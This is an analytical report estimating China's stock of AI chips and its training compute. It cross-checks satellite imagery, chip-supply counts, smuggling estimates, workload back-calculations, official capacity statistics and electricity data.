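The three Chinese sites in the table have 236,000 H100e, or 9 percent of the 2.62 million in the official count for September 2026. The share was also about 9 percent at the end of 2025, when the sites had about 174,000 H100e out of an estimated national total of about 2 million. That total is based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's total, had been smuggled into the country by then.

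Few other sites of this size seem to exist. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data-center hubs and found only two sites, the Ulanqab campus and a Huawei site in Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Wuhu has 100,000 H100e, the four sites have 13 percent of the official total. The remaining 2.3 million H100e would fill about 230 sites of 10,000 H100e each. China counted only 42 clusters of roughly ten thousand chips or more at the end of 2025, although the number has surely grown since. So either a lot of compute is in small centers, or the search missed some clusters with far more than ten thousand chips, or the official total includes uninstalled chips.

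Analysts can't reliably estimate China's total AI compute by scaling up from the known sites, because those sites are not a random sample. Epoch AI looks for the largest facilities and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. New campuses are also likely to have newer chips than other Chinese data centers, so their power per H100-equivalent may not be typical.

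Dividing the sum by the share of compute that the sites cover would give a total only if that share were known independently. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of compute worldwide, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It gets this figure by comparing the database with its own estimate of chips sold, so using the figure to check the number of chips would be circular. Coverage in China also appears to be much lower than the world average.

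A few sites can still help explain changes in the national total. The official count rose by 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, an unusually large increase that may have come partly from better counting. According to Epoch AI's dates, three buildings at Ulanqab opened that November and December, adding 102,000 H100e, or about 100 EFLOPS in FP16. If the operator registered them promptly, this campus accounts for almost a fifth of the increase. That supports the view that many of the chips were new, but the opening dates are assumptions, and the official count may have included the chips earlier or later.

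### Buildings that images don't reveal

Analysts can detect AI hardware in an old building by looking for new cooling equipment, as they did at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. The company installed new chillers on six existing buildings there between July 2024 and the end of 2025, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) published. In December 2025, some of the chillers had snow in their fan openings while others were clear. The analysts inferred that the clear ones were running, since warm air would have melted the snow. They estimate that the site holds about 213,000 H20s.

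This method works only if the conversion changes the outside of the building. If a company replaced ordinary servers with AI servers and used the existing cooling, satellite images would show little change. Some data centers never have visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Similarly, the weak cooling at Horinger's North zone makes a large AI cluster there unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller number of chips spread thinly through the buildings.

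Rented buildings cause a different problem, because an image doesn't show which company's chips are inside and one cooling system may serve several tenants. In Atlanta, Elon Musk's company xAI occupies part of a building owned by the landlord QTS, so the analysts used a chip count from local government documents instead of attributing the building's cooling to xAI. Comparable documents are harder to find for Chinese sites, and renting is common there. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-center capacity and rents nearly all of that share.

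Mapping far more buildings doesn't solve this problem. Everlyn and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis have mapped over 1,000 Chinese facilities of all kinds, with more than 24 GW of capacity. That is a large part of the 32 GW that Rystad counted at the end of 2025, but the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers by then. The two capacity figures may also use different definitions, and SemiAnalysis reports that published estimates of Chinese data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its model includes tenants and construction dates for individual buildings but doesn't yet include AI capacity.

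Construction can also be too fast for yearly images to capture. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, so an analyst relying on those images could see only the finished building.

### Images as independent verification

Satellite images are more reliable for checking claims about construction than for measuring compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked such a claim about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the visible metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also postponed the opening. It first promised a working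 facility by the third quarter of 2025, then changed the date to December 2026 for the first phase.

Many Chinese capacity figures are also announcements, so satellite images would be useful for checking them. The images could show that construction has not begun at a site with an announced target. They would be less useful for detecting whether an operator had exaggerated the number of chips in a real building.

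The study's second case was the original Colossus site in Memphis. Epoch AI's method put its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW. According to the study, such estimates are useful as approximations of capacity, but not as measurements of energy use. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data-center project, so this favorable view of the method isn't fully independent.

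The Federation of American Scientists also warns that satellite images are poor tools for finding data centers without other clues. Even large data centers can look like ordinary industrial buildings, and small ones may occupy parts of existing buildings. The Federation recommends satellite monitoring for countries with little transparency, including China, and as one of several methods for checking an international agreement on AI. Images would give early warning of a project as large as DeepSeek's planned gigawatt site at Ulanqab, but much less warning of chips being moved into existing buildings. The Ulanqab site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

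Thermal images may eventually provide better evidence of activity. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which according to the study should be enough to show useful detail on data-center buildings. Repeated images might reveal that a large idle cluster had started work. However, training and inference both produce heat, and a single thermal image would not show which one was running.

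## Counts of chips and of workloads as cross-checks

Two kinds of estimate use neither electricity data nor official capacity figures, so they can serve as a check on both. One adds up the AI chips that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented. The other works backward from the amount of AI work those companies do. ChinaTalk published one of each in April 2026, by different authors, and both came to about 2.8 million H100e. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the workload estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many chips are idle. The chip count is a more useful check. It puts about 1.8 million H100e inside China, 13 percent more than the official capacity at the end of 2025.

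### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk divides the chips by how Chinese companies got access to them.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

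The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which assumes that all four errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is narrower, at roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors may cancel out, as when a chip that a company claims to run in Malaysia but has secretly shipped to China is counted in the fourth row instead of the second.

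Legal imports are the most certain part because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which make up almost half of this row. Another quarter comes from only 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

Huawei accounts for 78 percent of the Chinese-designed compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. The 910C figure may be too low, since Cottier and Bye put sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Using their figure would add about 195,000 H100e, although some of those chips were sold after ChinaTalk's data ends. The count also relies on Huawei's rated speeds, and Epoch AI expects the chips to perform worse in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

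Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of 20 million H100e. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. On the same basis, ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China is similar, at 1.16 million H100e, but it does not independently confirm the estimate because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

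Epoch AI reports that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, based on a different database that relies on customs records and domestic production. If that share also held at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100e, slightly more than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

### Smuggled chips

Public records directly document very few smuggled chips, so any national estimate has to scale up from a small number of known cases. In a study of smuggling routes, C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

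Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the number from both ends of the trade:

1. On the export side, it lists cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It reduces this for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for undetected smuggling. The result is about 530,000.
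2. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid such sellers. The result is about 700,000.

Each calculation contains a guess that could change the answer severalfold. In the first, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, and gives a range of 10 to 80 percent. In the second, it assumes that a typical seller handles about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

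Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000 H100e. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips.

ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is not an independent check, because it and Epoch AI's calculation of sales inside China both draw on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counts each one as a full H100e. About a third were probably the older and slower A100, so Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, the Supermicro court case, once public, raised ChinaTalk's simulated estimate by 30 percent,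 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Evidence since April 2026 could lower or raise Epoch AI's count. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which would remove 111,000 H100e from Epoch AI's list. But he cites a report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much those shipments overlap with the cases Epoch AI had already counted.

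Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on information from sellers or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. However, some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and the figures exclude smuggled goods declared as something else.

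SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest recent figure, more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. Assuming this is IT power, it equals 1.2 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 2.1 million if all are B200s. The figure includes most of 2026, so it could be consistent with Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, and outsiders can check only the trade statistics it publishes. For example, these show that servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers.

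### Chips rented abroad

The largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total is the compute that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk added up the possible sizes of known foreign clusters, especially one that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would say. The US government did not know either. In August 2026, one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

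King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between about 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower limit is the total of reported deals. For the upper limit, King starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that are not for rent, such as those reserved for American AI laboratories. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit, because nothing in the reporting suggests rentals on the scale of the upper one.

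Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e. China would need 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's figure.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites. This objection is weak because distance from users hardly matters for training. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

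The amount of rented compute could now change quickly. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected it to grow from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). A month later the United States issued a rule that restricts Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strictly enforcing restrictions on rentals and smuggling, and ending H200 sales, would raise America's lead in compute in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. This implies that rentals, smuggling and H200 sales would otherwise supply half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

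The rented chips do not appear in Chinese electricity data and should not appear in China's official capacity figures either. Only the other three rows of ChinaTalk's table, which total 1.82 million H100e, can serve as a cross-check on those statistics.

### Working backward from workloads

ChinaTalk's second estimate asks how many chips China's AI services need. It has four steps:

1. Inference of all kinds would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously.
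2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 431,000 installed H100e.
3. Training needs another 128,000, a figure based on how many models Chinese developers train. The two together come to about 558,000.
4. At any moment, only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk first added up separate guesses for each use. The largest is 50,000 H100e for companies that build AI models into their own software. For that figure, it began with OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 customers each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, these customers would need 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then added a rough allowance for other American providers and assumed that Chinese companies use 40 percent as much as American ones.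 Another 45,000 H100e covers surveillance, military and industrial uses, for which ChinaTalk had almost no data.

These guesses affect the total less than the last step, which assumes that 20 percent of the chips are working. If 10 percent are working, the total is 5.6 million H100e, and if 30 percent are, it is 1.9 million. ChinaTalk considers this whole range plausible. It chose 20 percent based on conversations and published opinion, much of which probably comes from the same reports of idle data centers that describe only part of the market.

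The last step also counts idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips idle between requests or between training runs. Of these, 237,000 are running inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 are training. Dividing the combined 271,000 by 0.2 gives 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's total. The original calculation would be correct if 20 percent were the share of purchased chips that companies have put into service, but then four fifths of China's chips would be in storage, in transit or otherwise out of service.

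The two totals of 2.8 million don't cover the same chips either. The workload estimate divides by a share of the chips that China has bought, whereas over a third of the supply-side total consists of chips that Chinese companies only rent. A fair comparison is between the corrected 1.4 million and the 1.8 million inside China. These still agree reasonably well, but choosing a different share between 10 and 30 percent would have given anything from 0.9 to 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's two estimates were finished before either result was shared, so the original match at 2.8 million was mostly luck and not the result of adjusting one number to fit the other.

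The calculation is more informative as a check on ChinaTalk's workload estimate. If China has 1.8 million H100e and the workload occupies 271,000, then 15 percent of its chips are in use. Even the most pessimistic credible reports give a higher figure, which suggests that ChinaTalk underestimated the workload.

### The objection from 140 trillion tokens

A reader of ChinaTalk made a similar point using the official figure of 140 trillion tokens a day. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, one H100e handles 19.2 million tokens a day, so China would need 7.3 million H100e running continuously. That is 31 times ChinaTalk's estimate for inference and well above the top of its range for all the chips China can use.

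The weak point in this objection is its rate of tokens per H100e-hour. Elsewhere in the same article, ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. That comes to 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, about 16 times the objection's rate. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would take about 470,000 H100e.

Each rate can be right for some services. Small models need far less arithmetic per token than large ones, and a chip can process a long document much faster than it can generate one. The official total doesn't separate large models from small ones or input from output, so it can't be reliably converted into a number of chips.

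To handle the government's token total, the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's supply-side count would have to average 2.1 million tokens an hour each, even if they did nothing but inference day and night. So 0.8 million is too low for a national average, unless the government's total is inflated. Even at the higher rate, the tokens would take twice as much compute as ChinaTalk allows for all inference, which includes work such as video recommendations that may not appear in the token count.

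ChinaTalk also used its method to forecast that China would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference doubled that year, and 11 million if it grew fivefold. These forecasts assume that the idle share stays constant as demand rises. Owners would probably use their idle chips first, so demand can grow much faster than the number of chips.

### Comparing the chips with official capacity

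The industry ministry's total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 equals 1.61 million H100e, or 88 percent of the 1.82 million in ChinaTalk's count. Most of ChinaTalk's data also ends in late 2025, although its figures for some small Chinese chipmakers end in June.

The official figure is in FP16, while ChinaTalk's H100e are based on 8-bit speed. Most chips count as nearly the same number of H100e in either format, but the official EFLOPS must be divided by the H100's FP16 speed. Dividing 1,590 EFLOPS by the 8-bit speed would give only 0.80 million H100e, and China would seem to have more than twice as many chips as it reports.

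Extending the chip count to other dates requires rough assumptions. During 2025, Chinese companies gained at most about 1.1 million H100e from Huawei, other domestic makers and smugglers. If half of that arrived after June, the mid-2025 stock was about 1.3 million. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered China. If other Chinese chipmakers grew at the same rate as Huawei and smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, the stock reached about 3.0 million by September.

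| End of | Official capacity (million H100e) | Chip count (million H100e) | Official as share of chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.80 | about 1.3 | about 60% |
| December 2025 | 1.61 | 1.8 | 88% |
| September 2026 | 2.62 | about 3.0 | about 87% |

This helps to explain why official capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by 0.81 million H100e. New chips could account for the whole rise only if more than 70 percent of the year's supply had arrived after June and operators had installed and registered those chips immediately. Wider coverage probably accounts for part of it. In the first nine months of 2026, the two measures grew by similar amounts, the official total by 1.0 million H100e and the estimated stock by 1.1 to 1.2 million.

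The official total should be somewhat lower than the chip count. ChinaTalk's count includes chips that have burned out, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to a working data center. Owners of smuggled chips also have reason not to register them. Yet the official total for December is higher than the 1.37 million legal and Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count. Either many owners register smuggled chips, or operators overstate their capacity, or China made more chips than ChinaTalk counted. The chip count is too imprecise to show which explanation is right, since its 90 percent range for chips inside China is about 1.4 to 2.7 million if its errors are independent.

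The rough match between the official total and the chip count makes both a large hidden pool of chips and large-scale fabrication in the official total unlikely. If the official total had been twice the chip count, China would have had a large unknown supply of chips, or operators would have been reporting inflated speeds. If it had been half, many chips would have been in warehouses or hidden from the register, or smuggling would have been much smaller than Epoch AI and ChinaTalk believe.

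The Institute for Progress has a higher total of 4.6 million H100e for October 2026. About 1 million of that is rented abroad, which would leave 3.6 million in China. The official total for September is 73 percent of that. The institute may assume more smuggling, and if it is right, a larger share of China's chips is missing from the register.

### Comparing the chips with electricity use

The chip count is broken down by type, so it can also test the assumption that China's AI chips need about 2 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. The table applies the power figures for each type of chip to ChinaTalk's numbers, assuming that smaller Chinese makers' chips are as efficient as Huawei's and that smuggled chips are a mix of H100s and B200s.

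| Chips | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e | IT power at full load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Other legal imports | 239,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Other Chinese makers | 204,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,820,000 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The average is 2.1 kilowatts, so the assumption holds up well. The H20s provide 12 percent of the compute but would use about 30 percent of the power.

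If all these chips were in service and drew 70 percent of their maximum power, they would use 2.7 GW, or about a fifth of the average IT power of all Chinese computing centers in 2025. AI's actual share that year was lower, because many of the chips arrived late in the year and others were idle. The chip count therefore supports a value near the bottom of the 10 to 40 percent range for AI's share of data-center electricity. If the share had been 40 percent, working AI chips would have drawn 5.5 GW on average, more than all the chips in ChinaTalk's count could draw at full load. Either ChinaTalk missed a large number of chips, or AI's share was much less than 40 percent.

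## From installed capacity to training compute

No Chinese statistic records how much of the country's AI hardware trains models. In the most detailed outside estimate, ChinaTalk put Chinese developers' training use at 298 million H100e-hours a year. That converts to about 4 × 10²⁶ operations for the whole country, less than Epoch AI's estimate for one American model, Grok 4. The true total is probably higher, because two mid-sized Chinese companies alone seem to have bought at least 40 percent as many chip-hours. Even a total three times as large would be too small to notice in national electricity figures.

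### How ChinaTalk reached 298 million hours

ChinaTalk started from DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which it raised to about 4.2 million. It then guessed how much training each of three groups does in a year: five large companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), ten mid-sized laboratories, and five state or military-linked developers. It also allowed for video and image models, simulations for self-driving cars, failed experiments, and about 50 million H100e-hours of general research. The total equals about 71 runs of V3's adjusted size.

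Dividing 298 million by 2,336 working hours per chip gives a pool of about 128,000 H100e, or 7 percent of the 1.8 million inside China. The size of this pool depends on ChinaTalk's assumption that training clusters work four months a year. The number of chip-hours doesn't, so it is the better starting point for a conversion:

1. Multiplying 298 million hours by 3,600 seconds gives 1.07 × 10¹² chip-seconds.
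2. At the H100's peak FP16 speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that is 1.06 × 10²⁷ operations.
3. If the chips achieve 35 percent of peak, they perform 3.7 × 10²⁶.

Thirty-five percent is a favorable assumption. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800s, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on answers it generates. At 15 percent, the national total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶.

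If all 1.8 million H100e in China trained models continuously at 35 percent of peak, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations a year. ChinaTalk's estimate is less than 2 percent of that, and some of the training it covers used chips rented abroad.

### What two companies spent

Stock-market filings suggest that ChinaTalk's total is too low. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and that Zhipu (now Z.ai) spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. At the rental prices they assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the two companies could have bought 119 to 238 million hours on H800s, or 40 to 80 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for the whole country.

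If ChinaTalk's ten mid-sized laboratories each bought as much compute as the average of MiniMax and Zhipu, they would together use 0.6 to 1.2 billion H100e-hours a year, excluding ByteDance and Alibaba. This range may be too high, because MiniMax and Zhipu are probably larger than most of the ten, since both were able to list in Hong Kong. Some of their spending paid for generating training data, which is technically inference, and for hours when rented chips were idle. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, so the number of operations would rise by less than the number of hours. Still, a national total of 10²⁷ operations is at least as plausible as 4 × 10²⁶.

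The final run, which produces the released model, takes only a small part of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu put its share of spending at 22.6 percent for MiniMax, 12.3 percent for Zhipu and 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. An agreement that limited only final runs would therefore not cover most of this computing.

### Comparison with single training runs

The table compares single training runs with ChinaTalk's national total. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates the figures for LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives the figure for recent frontier models, and Epoch AI gives the one for Grok 4.

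| Training run | Operations | Share of 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, at 35% of peak | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.5% |
| Recent frontier models | about 10²⁶ | 27% |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 135% |

Cunningham estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses per token by the number of training tokens, then by six. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used to train K3, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure, which makes the K3 estimate much less reliable.

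These runs are another reason to think ChinaTalk's total is too low. If Chinese developers used 12 to 23 percent of that total for final runs, as Zhipu and MiniMax did, they could complete only two or three runs the size of K3's a year, or five to eight the size of LongCat's. That seems few for a country where nine companies released leading models in a single month.

The comparison with Grok 4 is closer in chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 83 percent of ChinaTalk's total. If the run also took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the chips reached 57 percent of their FP16 peak, which is high. Part of the run may have used 8-bit numbers, or one of the estimates may be wrong, since both rely on vague public statements by xAI.

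Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, but there may be larger ones. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, a single run could now be several times ChinaTalk's total for China, but developers seldom publish the figures needed to confirm this.

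### Why capacity doesn't add up to large runs

Chips that train a model together must continually exchange results, and fast links between them are scarcer than arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk, eight Nvidia B200s can read their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes per second but exchange data with one another at only 14.4 terabytes per second. Weaker chips make this worse because a training run needs more of them, and therefore more communication. The links between small data centers in different cities are much slower still.

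Chips from different makers are also hard to combine. Cunningham reports that Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025 and that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. These chips use different software, communication systems and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips.

H100-equivalents (H100e) also overstate how much training Huawei chips can do relative to Nvidia's. In Cunningham's model, one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five Huawei Ascends in inference but eight to ten in frontier training. Raw arithmetic speed accounts for a ratio of only three to five. One H100e of Huawei chips would therefore do between a third and two thirds as much training as one H100e of Nvidia's newest chips.

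Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers used Western chips to train over 90 percent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024. They also report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still train on Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

Public documentation isn't enough to establish how common this is. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of them and no sign of any training chip for more than 40 percent. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose own documents showed training on Ascend chips. The method may be biased toward Nvidia because it counts use of Nvidia's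 CUDA software as strong evidence.

A preference for Nvidia chips reduces the hardware available for large runs, but still leaves more than ChinaTalk's pool includes. ChinaTalk counts about 570,000 H100e in H800s and smuggled chips, more than four times the 128,000 in the pool.

LongCat shows that the obstacles can be overcome at a moderate scale. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to return to an earlier saved version. Cunningham considers this technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days on chips similar to Huawei's 910B. He also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs could train a model of K3's size in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. ChinaTalk's claim that a country with mostly weak chips could not train the next generation of frontier models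 is therefore too strong for runs of LongCat's size. It may still hold for much larger runs, since LongCat needed only a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations typical of recent frontier models.

Fast connections between cities could make scattered hardware more useful. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-center company Introl, reports a claim that a Chinese test network linking 40 cities achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That percentage means little without the model's size and the number of chips at each site. Ostrovsky expects American companies to link large data centers by fiber when one site can no longer get enough power, which is easier than joining hundreds of small centers.

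### A gigawatt without training

A data center's large electricity load is weak evidence of training compute, because the chips may be used for inference. DeepSeek's planned site at Ulanqab, for example, would have 160,000 Huawei chips, reportedly for inference. TechNode identifies them as Ascend 950DTs, but The Next Web notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the site and that nobody has disclosed whether it has signed a contract for the chips.

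A 1 GW site running at full load all year would use 8.8 TWh, more than all of Ulanqab's internet data services use now. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei's Horinger site imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power and half an H100e for each Ascend 950, so the reported 160,000 chips would need about 280 MW, only part of the site's capacity, and provide about 78,000 H100e. If DeepSeek used them for training all year, at the 30 percent of peak that Huawei has reported for one of its own large runs, they would perform 7 × 10²⁶ operations, about twice ChinaTalk's total for China. The same electricity use would therefore be consistent with no training at all or with more training than ChinaTalk estimates for the whole country.

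Ulanqab already has another project of this kind. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus there in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Envision advertises its token output, which suggests the campus is for inference, but it could also be used for training.

Training and inference also overlap, so chips bought for inference can help produce a new model. Cunningham points out that reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model to generate answers, which suits the same chips as serving users. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek already has about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these chips could handle its current inference and much of its post-training, the stages that refine a model after its main training run.

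### The smallest cluster the statistics could reveal

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 converts chip-hours into electricity by multiplying the H100's rated 700 watts by 2.03 to account for other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw about three quarters of their maximum power. The result is 310 GWh for Grok 4. The same method gives 3.6 GWh for DeepSeek V3, or almost 5 GWh if the chips drew full power.

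The table shows one V3 run at full power, a 100 MW cluster and a 1 GW campus as shares of various totals. The shares for the cluster and campus are based on running at full load all year. The totals for Guangdong, Ulanqab and Shaoguan are twice their figures for the first half of 2026.

| Data-center electricity | TWh a year | V3 run | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2030 forecast | 800 | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 1% |
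| China, 2025 | 170 | 0.003% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Guangdong | 12 | 0.04% | 7% | 73% |
| Zhangjiakou | 9.5 | 0.05% | 9% | 92% |
| Ulanqab | 8 | 0.06% | 11% | 110% |
| Shaoguan | at most 2.6 | at least 0.2% | at least 34% | at least 340% |

At 2 kilowatts per H100e and a PUE of 1.4, all the training in ChinaTalk's estimate would use about 0.8 TWh, or 0.5 percent of China's data-center electricity in 2025. A single 100 MW cluster could do all of it. Such a cluster would take about three months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. With Nvidia B200s, the run would take about a month and use 0.05 percent of China's yearly data-center electricity.

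The national total is much too imprecise to reveal a cluster of that size. If the Administration rounded its figure to the nearest 10 TWh, the rounding error could be as large as the consumption of 570 MW running all year. The difference between the two published growth rates for 2025, 18.1 percent and about 30 percent, amounts to 13 TWh, or 1.5 GW running all year. Rystad's estimate is 48 TWh lower than the official one, equivalent to 5.5 GW. Part of that gap exists because the two estimates cover different facilities, which matters less to an analyst comparing years within the same series.

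A single site will also become harder to notice as the total grows. Sun and Yang (2026), in *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*, report that in October 2026 the Administration repeated its forecast of at least 100 TWh of growth a year. A new gigawatt campus would account for less than 9 percent of one year's increase. The monthly series for internet data services isn't precise enough either, since Xinhua reports it only to the nearest 0.1 TWh, and a 137 MW load uses that much in a month.

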